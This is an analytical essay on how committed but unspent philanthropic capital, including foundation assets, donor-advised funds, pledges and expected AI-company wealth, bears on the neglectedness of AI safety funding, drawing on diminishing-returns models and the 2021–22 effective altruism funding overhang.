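# Committed but Unspent Philanthropic Money and the Neglectedness of AI Safety

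## What neglectedness measures and what counts as committed money

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, either through human misuse or because people lose control of the systems. AI companies do some of this work in-house and governments fund some, but charitable donations fund much of the independent field.

The gifts pay for technical research, policy work and the training of people who could do either. FAR.AI, a research group, is a typical recipient on the technical side (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running directory of the field's donors, includes examples of policy and training grants. The Astralis Foundation supports the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI, and BlueDot Impact, a training organization, gives individuals up to $200,000 to move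 into the field full-time. Grant sizes vary enormously. Epoch AI, which publishes data on the trajectory of AI, recently got $68 million over three years from a single funder. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, made more than 820 grants over nine years for just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Its successor's launch post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs.

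A few very rich people supply most of this money. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is a newcomer.

These donors and others like them have much more money than they have given away so far. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving's AI team, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought another large pool of AI wealth closer to being spendable. Someone choosing today between AI safety and another cause, such as malaria,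 has to decide whether this unspent money makes AI safety less neglected.

### Why a dollar's value depends on the other dollars

The idea of neglectedness comes from a framework that Coefficient Giving first drew up and that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, later made quantitative. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that an extra dollar does into scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better the world would be if we solved the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem we would expect to solve by doubling the resources that go to it. Neglectedness is how few resources go to it already. *Against neglectedness*, an essay by a critic of the framework, sets the factors out as ratios, and in that form it is easy to see why they multiply:

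> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel. What remains on the right is good done per extra dollar, which is what we wanted.

The last ratio, neglectedness, is one divided by the resources the problem already has. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field that gets $100 million a year and a 0.1% increase for a field that gets $1 billion. If the two problems are equally large and doubling the effort would solve the same fraction of each, the extra $1 million does ten times as much good in the smaller field.

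This reasoning assumes diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. If R is total resources, progress grows like ln(R) and the value of the next dollar falls like 1/R. It warns that returns might increase at very small scales or inside a single growing organization, and that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people are neglecting the problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about those it affects. A field can also be short of money because well-informed donors looked at it and found little worth funding.

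80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in "direct annual spending" lowers a problem's score by two points. A problem that gets $100,000 a year or less scores 12, one that gets $100 million scores 6, $1 billion scores 4, $10 billion scores 2, and $100 billion scores 0. 80,000 Hours also scores problems by their number of full-time staff and active supporters, and a problem's final score is the lowest of the three.

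R is the number of people or dollars "currently being dedicated" to the problem, and the scoring table uses annual spending. On a plain reading, a billion dollars in a donor's brokerage account adds nothing to R, even if the donor sincerely intends to spend it on AI safety. But the same article also includes a rule of thumb, which is to ask how likely it is that someone else will step in if you don't work on the problem. If a rich donor is waiting to fund that work, the answer might be "very likely", and the unspent money then matters a good deal.

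80,000 Hours writes that some problems might receive much more future effort than others, and that it has no general way to deal with this. It offers two partial remedies. The first is to avoid giving any area an extremely low neglectedness score. This doesn't suit a field that expects much more money, because expected money is a reason to distrust very high scores. The article is also reluctant to give very high scores, but only because somebody obscure is usually already working on any problem. The second remedy is to "consider the future direction of resources" as well as resources today, which is sensible but leaves open how much a future dollar should count.

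Much useful work on a problem is indirect, as when general biomedical research happens to help with ageing. In its framework, 80,000 Hours leaves this work out of neglectedness and instead lowers the solvability score, since doubling the direct effort will achieve less if others have already tried the promising approaches. One could treat future money the same way, but the result would be right only if one already knew how much that money was going to achieve, and people disagree about that.

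Units are also a problem, because spending is a flow, in dollars per year, while a fortune is a stock. Suppose donors have set aside $10 billion for a field. The field scores 2 if we assume they will spend it all next year, and about 4.6 if we assume they will spend it evenly over twenty years, at $500 million a year. On the framework's own assumptions, the guess about timing alone changes the value of an extra dollar by a factor of twenty.

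### The forms that unspent money takes

In this report, committed capital means money that donors hold for a field, have pledged to it or are expected to give it, but have not yet paid to anyone working in it. Some of these commitments are very loose.

Of these, the assets of a US private foundation are the most tightly committed, at least in timing. The foundation's board controls the money, but federal law requires it to pay some out each year. The starting figure, according to the IRS's *Minimum investment return*, is 5% of the market value of the foundation's assets, after subtracting any debt it took on to buy them and excluding property it uses directly for its charitable work. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* gives the example of a foundation with $1 million. It deducts 1.5% for cash on hand, takes 5% of the remaining $985,000, and subtracts $1,000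 of tax already paid, which leaves $48,250 to distribute. A foundation that distributes too little owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, and a further 100% if it doesn't make up the difference within 90 days of a formal notice. Foundations may also set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

The 5% payout rule is a weak constraint for this purpose. A foundation whose investments earn more than it pays out can obey the rule forever and keep growing. The rule also doesn't restrict which causes a foundation funds, so one that talks mainly about AI can meet its 5% with grants to museums. And the rule is for American private foundations, while several of the field's funders are based in Europe.

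A donor-advised fund (DAF) is a charitable account inside a larger charity, the sponsoring organization. According to the IRS, once the donor has paid in, the sponsor has legal control and the donor can only advise on grants and investments. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) adds that the gift is irrevocable, that sponsors nearly always follow the donor's advice, and that no minimum payout applies. The money therefore never has to reach a working charity.

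Donor-advised funds (DAFs) held $326.45 billion in 2024 and paid out 25.3%, according to industry figures in ECFA's *Senators Introduce Bill to Expand Charitable Giving Options from IRAs*. But an average can hide many dormant accounts. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of 2,600 accounts at Michigan community foundations, where 35% paid out nothing in 2020. The study left out the big national sponsors, which hold most of the assets. A private foundation can also meet its 5% annual payout requirement by giving to a DAF, which has no payout deadline. DeVaan and Collins, in *Will New Laws Force More Payout?*, call ending this practice a commonsense change but don't expect such a law anytime soon.

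Pledged money stays with the donor. If the pledge is legally binding, the charity can enforce it on the schedule the document sets. If it is revocable, the donor may lawfully change their mind and never has to pay. Donors who keep charitable money in DAFs have a particular reason to avoid binding pledges because, as PolicyRisk notes, they cannot recommend a grant that would satisfy one. Announcements of future giving commit the donor even less. Manifund records that the Navigation Fund, entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The money seems never to have materialized, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

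Shares that the owner cannot yet sell are a further step away from a grant. After a stock market listing, insiders usually face a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell or give away most of their holdings. They otherwise keep control of the shares. When the lock-up ends, they may sell or do nothing, and the price may have changed by then. The same share can be both locked up and pledged, so adding these categories together will count some money twice.

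The last category is gifts that people merely expect. There may be no document behind them, only a forecast about what newly rich people will do. The Transformative AI Fund's launch post cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending across all causes. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, treats such totals as a starting point to be reduced, because some of the wealth won't be liquid, some of the liquid part will sit unspent, and much of what donors do spend will go to other causes. Nobody controls this money on behalf of AI safety, and nothing requires its owners to give any of it away.

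### What the field spends now

The best available baseline for these sums is the table in the November 1, 2026 edition of the Manifund bulletin. Many of the table's figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
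| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M |

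The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. By comparison, Manifund's grant database, Trace, had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026, with grants going back to 2007. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the growth from 2025 to 2026 lowers the field's neglectedness score from about 4.5 points to about 3.5. By that measure, AI safety lost roughly two-thirds of its neglectedness in one year, even without counting unspent money.

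A mid-2026 forum estimate was lower, at about $1.6 billion for the year, including roughly $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving and $400 million from everyone else. It used a slightly narrow definition of AI safety, which affects the total. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" program, for instance, covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety, so a strict count could exclude much of that row. Manifund also includes all of SFF's 2025 giving, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* traced only 86% of it to AI.

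Even the largest funder's total depends on which grants are counted. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, the sum of the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. According to the same post, that portfolio is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, not counting biosecurity. Elsewhere, Coefficient Giving expects to move around $1 billion across AI and biosecurity combined. These last two figures can't both be exact, and the difference could easily be larger than the whole budget of most funders in the table.

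Double counting matters less. Some funders give to others in the list, so the same dollar can appear in two rows. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's platform by November, and the old Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Manifund says overlaps like these shouldn't change the overall picture, and it is right, since removing every row from Lightcone Commons down would lower the 2026 total by only $138 million.

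A bigger problem is that much of the "spending" in the table has not been spent yet. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, which can cover several years of work, as its $68 million commitment to Epoch AI covers three. Longview's $200 million is a target from hiring materials that it has since taken down. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs but had disbursed nearly $200 million. The baseline therefore tends to overstate the cash reaching charities. It also tends to understate total direct effort, because it excludes what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves. For philanthropy in 2026, $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year seems a reasonable rough estimate.

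People who compare that figure with the tens of billions of dollars committed but unspent have reached three different conclusions about what to count. The first is to count all the money the field can reasonably expect, because the next donor's money will end up competing with it for the same opportunities. The second is to count only what funders have paid out, because unspent money is not yet paying anyone to do the work. The third is to count expected money at a discount that reflects how likely it is to arrive, how well the field could use it, and how much of the work it could fund today will still be possible when it arrives.

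## The case for counting all the money the field can expect

Suppose a donor gives $1 million today to an excellent AI safety project that nobody else has funded yet. If a richer donor would otherwise have paid for the project next year, the gift in effect frees $1 million of that donor's money for the next project on their list. If tens of billions of dollars are coming, that list will get very long, and today's gift will end up adding one more project near the bottom rather than the excellent one.

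The best argument for counting money that nobody has spent yet assumes that returns diminish and that today's and tomorrow's donors choose from the same list of projects. If both assumptions hold, the value of a dollar depends on the total that everyone will spend before the world needs a solution, which includes more than this year's budget but excludes money that arrives too late.

Feng, mostly a critic of neglectedness, gives a version of this argument. If others are unlikely to fund an area later, they are unlikely to duplicate your investment. Feng treats this as a reason to care about neglectedness separate from diminishing returns.

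The field's largest funder has reasoned similarly about its own money. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, explained how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, advised Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. A dollar saved today adds to what the foundation gives when it is finally using up its capital, so a grant should be compared with this "last dollar". In 2015 Open Philanthropy had assumed that the last dollar would do at least as much good as a dollar given in cash to extremely poor people. A year later Karnofsky guessed that the last dollar would do more good than a gift to the top charities of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which rated most of them three to seven times as cost-effective as cash.

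To show why, Karnofsky imagined four separate developments, such as a surge of good opportunities to reduce AI risk, each with a 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities. The chance that at least one happens is 34%, and 34% of five is 1.7, so the last dollar would do more good on average than a dollar given to those charities, even if it did none when no such development happened. Karnofsky called the guess tentative and unstable. Still, the method treats a fortune as a single pool of money to be spent over decades, and the argument for counting future money depends on treating it that way.

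### Why the value of a dollar falls as 1/x

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a simple model of how much the rest of the money matters. In this model, the chance that a little extra work solves a problem is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the resources that go to the problem before we need a solution. 80,000 Hours' framework uses the same curve, but its x is one year's spending.

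The 1/x comes from ignorance about how hard the problem is. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt imagines a problem that people solve completely once they have spent some amount, D, and not at all before then. Nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten, so it is reasonable to spread our belief about D evenly across orders of magnitude.

Suppose, for illustration, that solving AI safety could cost anything from $100 million to $100 billion. That range contains three tenfold steps, and D has a one-in-three chance of lying in each. Raising total spending from $100 million to $1 billion costs $900 million and adds one-third to the chance of success. The second step adds just as much for $9 billion, and the third for $90 billion. At each step, a dollar adds a tenth as much to the chance of success as it did at the step before.

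Small steps work the same way. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage increases cover equal distances, and one extra dollar is an increase of 1/x. So:

> chance of success from one extra dollar = 1 ÷ (x × w)

Here w is the width of the range, which is the natural logarithm of the highest plausible cost divided by the lowest. In the example it is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. If the field spends $6.4 billion in total, an extra $100 million raises the chance of success by about 0.23 percentage points. If the field spends $56.4 billion, the same $100 million adds only about 0.026 points. A wrong guess about w would change both numbers but not their ratio.

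Cotton-Barratt wrote the 2015 report to answer a different question, which was whether to work on AI that might arrive within 20 years or on AI that might arrive 20 to 70 years out. In the model, the value of extra work on either problem is the probability that we face it, times the relevance of what we can do now, divided by the total resources the problem will get. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed at these quantities. Their median guesses were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the late problem would get ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable by these estimates, even though early AI was much less likely.

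The factor of ten for expected future work decided the result. Without it, the late problem would have come out well ahead. Guesses for that factor ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the result isn't very reliable, but the same reasoning applies to committed capital, because an extra dollar today matters less in a field that will get a lot of money later.

The model also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt doesn't believe this, and offers a second model in which early work attracts later work.

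### Averaging over money that may never arrive

Nobody knows x, because pledges can fall through and share prices can crash. Cotton-Barratt notes that under this kind of uncertainty we should average 1/x, not x. The quantity 1/x measures what an extra dollar is worth, and we want to know its average worth. Averaging x first gives a much more pessimistic answer.

Suppose the field expects to spend $1.6 billion a year for four years and must have its solution by the end of that time. Then x is $6.4 billion, leaving out past spending, which strictly belongs in x too. If another $50 billion is certain to arrive and be spent in time, x rises to $56.4 billion and the value of an extra dollar falls to 6.4/56.4, or about 11%, of what it was.

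If the $50 billion has only a 50% chance of arriving, the extra dollar keeps its full value half the time and 11% of it the other half, or about 56% on average. Someone who averaged the money first would add an expected $25 billion, get a total of $31.4 billion, and conclude that the dollar keeps only 20% of its value.

| Chance that the $50 billion arrives | Value left, averaging 1/x | Value left, averaging the money first | Certain extra sum with the same effect |
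|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 56% | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | 56% | 20% | $5.1 billion |
| 90% | 20% | 12% | $25 billion |
| 100% | 11% | 11% | $50 billion |

The last column is the most useful. A 50% chance of $50 billion lowers the value of a dollar only as much as a guaranteed $5.1 billion would, which is about a fifth of the expected $25 billion. Even at a 90% chance, the money counts for only about half its full size. So uncertain money should count, but for much less than its expected size. This matters for any large headline total, such as Benjamin Todd's 2021 estimate of the money committed to effective altruism, the movement in which the neglectedness framework developed.

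Once the possible sum is large, its exact size hardly matters. If the $50 billion were $500 billion, still at a 50% chance, the dollar would keep 51% of its value instead of 56%. It can't fall below 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the money never arrives and the dollar keeps its full value. Whether a substantial part of the AI fortunes reaches the field at all therefore matters more than whether those fortunes come to tens or hundreds of billions.

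Most of the expected value of a gift made today comes from the scenario where the large sums never arrive. In the 50% case, that share is about 90%. This is a reason to favor projects that would still be useful if the field stayed poor.

Cotton-Barratt's model, however, counts the resources a problem will get in the worlds where we have to face it. For AI safety, these are worlds where AI becomes very powerful, and shares in AI companies will probably be worth most in those worlds. The probability used in the model should therefore be higher than the overall chance that the shares hold their value. But if powerful AI comes very soon, the shares may become very valuable too late to pay for much. These two effects could easily be similar in size, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

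### How much depends on logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt's report ends with a warning that its conclusions depend considerably on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and could change substantially if returns declined at a different rate.

One objection is that AI safety is a field of many problems, not a single problem with one threshold. Cotton-Barratt argues in a companion essay that such fields also get roughly logarithmic returns. He assumes that the problems' difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude and that hard problems are as valuable on average as easy ones. Each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same number of problems. If people solve the easiest problems first, clearing each range costs ten times as much as clearing the one before and does about the same amount of good.

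Returns are still roughly logarithmic if researchers have no idea which problems are easy and divide their effort equally among all of them. Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Raising total effort from 200 units to 1,000 cut the marginal return to about a quarter of its earlier value. Logarithmic returns would have cut it to a fifth, which is close enough for most purposes.

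The essay excludes fields where one discovery is far more important than all the others, and AI safety might be such a field. For such fields, Cotton-Barratt suggests going back to the model of a single problem with an unknown threshold, which also gives 1/x.

Returns could still diminish more slowly than this. Economists often use a more general curve, in which the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/x^η. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1 and diminish more slowly when η is smaller. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used an η of 0.375 when it modeled GiveWell's giving. The essay also shows that such curves arise if the cost-effectiveness of opportunities follows a power law, with a few superb ones and many mediocre ones,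 and donors fund the best ones first. The more mediocre opportunities there are for each superb one, the smaller η is.

The illustrative example depends heavily on η. If an extra $50 billion is certain to arrive, a dollar keeps about 44% of its value with an η of 0.375, compared with 11% under logarithmic returns. If the money has a 50% chance of arriving, the dollar keeps about 72% with the same η of 0.375.

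GiveWell's figure may not carry over to AI safety, because GiveWell mostly funds things like bed nets. Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the essay, still leaned towards a logarithmic curve for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. But the gentler curve might suit opportunities to *fund* research, because a funder who advertises can find any amount of mediocre research to pay for. Cotton-Barratt added that where donors have taken all the best opportunities, the top remaining ones might be about equally good, which would also flatten the curve. AI safety fits both descriptions to some extent. An η somewhat below 1 therefore seems more plausible for it than exactly 1, in which case the logarithmic figures overstate how damaging future money is.

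Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, objects more broadly that returns curves differ in scale as well as shape, so knowing how much people have already invested in a problem doesn't tell you what the next dollar is worth. A billion dollars might exhaust the good ideas in one field and barely get another started. This is a serious problem for comparing AI safety with malaria. It is less serious for estimating how an extra $50 billion would change the value of the next dollar in AI safety, because the curve is the same before and after, and only its steepness is in doubt.

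### Whether all the money is in one pool

The argument also depends on future money going to the same opportunities as money spent today. If most of the $50 billion goes to one kind of work, other kinds may stay almost as short of money as they were.

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, another essay on the forum, proposes measuring neglectedness for each solution rather than for the whole problem. A crowded problem can include a good approach that nobody funds. Suppose one approach would get $640 million of the original $6.4 billion, but only $1 billion of the new $50 billion. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar for that approach would keep 39% of its value, compared with an average of 11% across the whole field.

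People can make any problem look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to do better in its framework and that someone could redefine a problem to make it look more pressing. A better approach, from Cotton-Barratt's model, is to weight resources by their relevance. A dollar spent on a different but related approach then counts partly toward x, according to how well it substitutes for yours. Nobody has good estimates of these weights, but a raw total of committed capital sets them all to one, which is almost certainly wrong.

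Money and people also aren't fully interchangeable. Feng points out that funders can move capital quickly, while talent takes time to develop, and gives AI safety as an example of a field that may lack qualified researchers more than it lacks money. If so, a large increase in funding makes a further donation less valuable and another good researcher more valuable. Someone choosing a career could therefore reasonably see the $50 billion as a reason to enter the field, even if a donor sees it as a reason to give elsewhere.

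Large funders also don't fill every gap that smaller donors leave. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy avoided fully closing the funding gap of every strong opportunity, because other donors would then learn to avoid the causes it liked. A small donor who fills part of such a gap is therefore adding at least some money that the large funder would not have given.

When a gift does free money, that money may leave the field. Open Philanthropy has described a method for its global health and wellbeing giving that aims to make the marginal dollar do equal good across causes. A funder who applied this rule to everything would stop adding money to AI safety once another cause offered more. The value of a dollar to the field would stop falling at roughly that point, and the field would never receive the whole fortune. This limit applies only to donors with broad interests. Donors who care only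 about AI might keep giving long after the returns had fallen below what malaria charities offer.

### When more money makes a dollar worth more

So far, future money has always lowered the value of a dollar given today. If returns *increase* over some range, future money raises it.

Feng argues that this happens often. Diminishing returns suit work like handing out bed nets, where each net does good independently of the others. Other work needs a large investment before it produces anything, becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, or improves with practice. Feng thinks most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening. One of Feng's examples is solar power. Renewable energy attracted a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, most of it for solar, yet solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Each further investment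 made the others more useful by building up the grid and storage that solar needs.

*A formalization of negelectness and it's implications*, also from the forum, has examples closer to research. People in a larger field can specialize more, and universities may start teaching a subject only once it passes a certain size. The essay's less obvious reason is that reducing the risk of human extinction becomes more valuable as that risk falls, because the future one protects is more likely to last.

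Cotton-Barratt's own essay on unknown difficulty allows for something similar. If solving a problem takes a breakthrough of unknown difficulty plus a large amount of predictable routine work, then spending less than the cost of the routine work can't solve it, and the curve isn't logarithmic in that range. Suppose a safety plan needs $5 billion of routine testing and has only $3 billion. News that another $3 billion is coming would make a donation today more valuable, because the plan might now work.

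The usual reply is that these effects occur early in a project or field. Cotton-Barratt says that logarithmic returns can break down toward the beginning or end of a field, and the formula fails at the very start, where it gives the first dollar infinite value. AI safety, with well over $1 billion a year, can already support specialists and fill a course. Increasing returns also can't last indefinitely, because a risk can't fall below zero. Diminishing returns are more likely for the field as a whole. But a new organization or an unfinished campaign for a law could still have increasing returns, and a donor considering one of those shouldn't apply the 11% figure to it.

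Another criticism is that a field's size may be no guide to where to give. If all donors were well informed and wanted the same things, they would move money around until the next dollar did the same amount of good in every field they funded. Large fields would then be the ones with more good opportunities, and a new donor would have no reason to avoid them because of their size.

This is a good objection to comparing fields by their past spending, but it is much weaker when applied to the money now coming from AI companies. That money exists because investors bid up the price of AI shares, not because anyone discovered excellent new safety projects. When a field's funding grows for reasons unrelated to its opportunities, we should expect the value of the next dollar to fall.

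## The funding overhang of 2021 and 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The money committed to it grew between 2015 and 2021 because Facebook's shares rose and cryptocurrency made a few members extremely rich. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued as early as 2015 that funding was growing faster than the number of people able to use it. He called the result a funding overhang, which means that committed capital is large compared with the people and projects ready to use it. In July 2021, he estimated the committed capital at about $46 billion in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, and other writers soon repeated the figure.

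### How Todd got to $46 billion

| Donors | Committed | How Todd valued it |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $22.5B | 90% of Moskovitz's net worth, which Forbes put at $25B |
| FTX team | $16.5B | Forbes put Sam Bankman-Fried at $16.2B; his co-founders also planned to give |
| GiveWell's other donors | $3.3B | $100M a year, discounted at 4% |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2B | Rough guess |
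| Founders Pledge | $0.8B | 25% of $3.1B pledged |
| Giving What We Can | $0.5B | $2.3B pledged, assuming 80% drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | $0.5B | Rough guess |
| Total | $46.1B | |

FTX was Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Founders Pledge members are entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they make from selling their companies. Giving What We Can members pledge a share of their income, usually 10%.

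Todd discounted the smallest sums most heavily. He took 75% off the Founders Pledge total and 80% off Giving What We Can's, but only 10% off Moskovitz's fortune. He counted the FTX fortune, the newest and riskiest, at slightly more than Forbes's figure for Bankman-Fried alone. He noted that the founders held most of the company and that the price would probably crash if they tried to sell a large part of it, but he didn't lower his figure to account for this.

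Some of the smaller figures in the total are doubtful. A gift of $100 million a year forever is worth $2.5 billion at a 4% discount rate, not $3.3 billion. Founders Pledge soon told Todd that its members had pledged $5.7 billion, not $3.1 billion, and he thought the share going to EA charities could be anywhere from 2.5% to 50%. None of this changes the total much, because Moskovitz and the FTX team made up 85% of it. The total depended mainly on Forbes's estimates of a few people's wealth, and such estimates can differ widely. In a November 2022 tweet that Sempere (2022) quotes, Moskovitz wrote that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was about right, apart from some $3 billion of missing foundation assets, and that Forbes's was about half of Bloomberg's.

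Todd wrote in July that the total could easily be off by $10 billion. That margin was too narrow by his own account, because he also wrote that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, which would have cut the total by $13 billion. In an October 2021 talk, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said that his figures could easily vary by a factor of five either way, which would put the total anywhere from $9 billion to $230 billion. In the version he posted on the EA Forum, he said that he hadn't checked the numbers with the donors.

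He put the 2015 total at about $10 billion and calculated that it had grown by 37% a year over five years. The period was closer to six years, which would make the annual growth rate about 29%. Most of this growth came from rising asset prices. Moskovitz's fortune and FTX together rose from $8 billion to $39 billion.

Todd compared this stock with annual giving of about $420 million, or 0.9% of the total. Open Philanthropy accounted for roughly 60% of the giving, GiveWell's other donors for 20%, and everyone else for the rest. He had estimated the giving in early 2020, using an average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, so the well-known 1% figure compares donors' wealth in mid-2021 with grants from two to four years earlier. In early 2020 Todd had thought that longtermist donors, who care most about the long-run future and so about risks such as human extinction, were giving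 around 3% of their capital a year, and the percentage fell mainly because the donors got richer.

Todd illustrated the size of the overhang with what he called semi-made-up numbers. He assumed that EA donors employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each, and that a fortune can pay out 2% a year without shrinking. In 2015, 2,500 people would have cost $75 million a year and $10 billion would have paid out $200 million, leaving $125 million unused. In 2021, 7,500 people would have cost $225 million and $50 billion would have paid out $1 billion, leaving $775 million. The calculation assumes donors can only pay for the time of people already in the movement. Todd said donors could also hire outsiders, such as academics, but he thought they would miss some of the best opportunities, which needed people who shared the movement's way of thinking.

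### How much of it was for AI safety

Most of the $46 billion would have gone to causes other than AI safety. Todd's follow-up for 80,000 Hours, *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), estimated that work on risks from AI received $40 million of the movement's $416 million in 2019, or about 10%, while global health received 44%. People surveyed at a 2020 meeting of EA organizations thought AI should ideally get 28% of the movement's money and labor. Applying 10% and 28% to the full $46 billion gives a range of $4.6 billion to $13 billion for AI.

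AI safety's share can also be estimated donor by donor. In a reply to a comment on the forum copy of *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd cited an estimate by Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger that the organization would split its money about equally between longtermism and global health and wellbeing. Half of the $22.5 billion, plus all of the FTX team's money, makes about $28 billion for longtermist causes. In 2019, AI received about a third of the movement's spending on longtermist causes and on building the movement itself. Survey respondents wanted AI to receive a little over half of the spending on longtermist causes alone. On these shares, AI safety could have expected $9 billion to $16 billion.

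A fair guess would therefore have been $5 billion to $16 billion, between a tenth and a third of the headline figure. This smaller estimate makes the overhang look worse, because at $40 million a year the money would have lasted AI safety 115 to 400 years, compared with 110 years for the movement as a whole. It also makes FTX more important, since FTX was 36% of Todd's total but nearly 60% of the longtermist money in this calculation.

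Later accounts often failed to distinguish money for longtermism from money for all causes. Another commenter on the forum copy said they often heard longtermists quote Open Philanthropy's $22 billion as if all of it were for longtermism. In a 2022 page on the value of longtermist donations, Giving What We Can introduced the subject with the $46 billion figure for all causes.

### What people concluded from it

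Todd's main conclusion was that people who could turn money into good projects had become scarcer than money. He meant researchers with ideas for big projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could evaluate them. He typically valued finding one more person who was a good fit for such a job as much as finding a donor who would give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. For junior and supporting roles, his figure was $400,000 to $4 million. He told people who were "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) to think seriously about switching.

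In 2021 and 2022, the argument for counting expected money turned into career advice and spread. *The 3rd wave of EA is coming*, a 2022 forum post, said that grantmakers had more money than projects to fund and that it was a good time to apply for a job at an EA organization or start a new one. A contributor to *What's the role of donations now that the EA movement is...* thought that most people in the movement could probably do more good by helping to spend its money than by adding to it.

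Readers asked why organizations didn't simply pay more if people were worth so much. Todd answered with an example in which ten employees each cost $100,000 and produce $1 million of value, for a surplus of $9 million. He guessed that doubling their salaries would attract only about 10% more people, because the most committed candidates didn't care much about money. Eleven employees at $200,000 would produce a slightly smaller surplus of $8.8 million. His critics thought that people in the movement responded to pay much like anyone else. If a 20% raise is enough to attract the eleventh person, the surplus rises to about $9.7 million. The overhang argument depends more on how people respond to pay than on the size of the fortunes, because people aren't really scarce if organizations can hire them at reasonable salaries.

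There were also enough applicants, but a few unusual skills were in short supply. Todd estimated that 80,000 Hours' job board listed about 240 supporting roles a year in its top problem areas, while perhaps 1,000 committed members were early in their careers and looking for such work.

In the October talk, Todd mainly encouraged people to think of more ambitious projects, including "megaprojects" that could use $100 million a year. The movement was giving away $400 million a year and needed to reach more than $1 billion, but many of its projects, including 80,000 Hours, would have struggled to spend more than $10 million a year well. Donors could already have spent billions on cash transfers to poor people or on green energy research, but they were holding out for projects perhaps ten times as good. They therefore kept a high funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar they required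 of a grant. Todd admitted that talk of an overhang had confused people by making it sound easy to get funding.

Todd also concluded that donors should give slightly more now and invest slightly less for later. The median respondent at the 2020 EA Leaders Forum thought that 3% of capital should be donated each year, which would have been about $1.4 billion. Todd called this argument fairly weak by itself, since the right pace also depends on how good the available grants are. One commenter, whose median guess for the arrival of transformative AI was 2030, thought 3% was much too low and suggested 10% or more.

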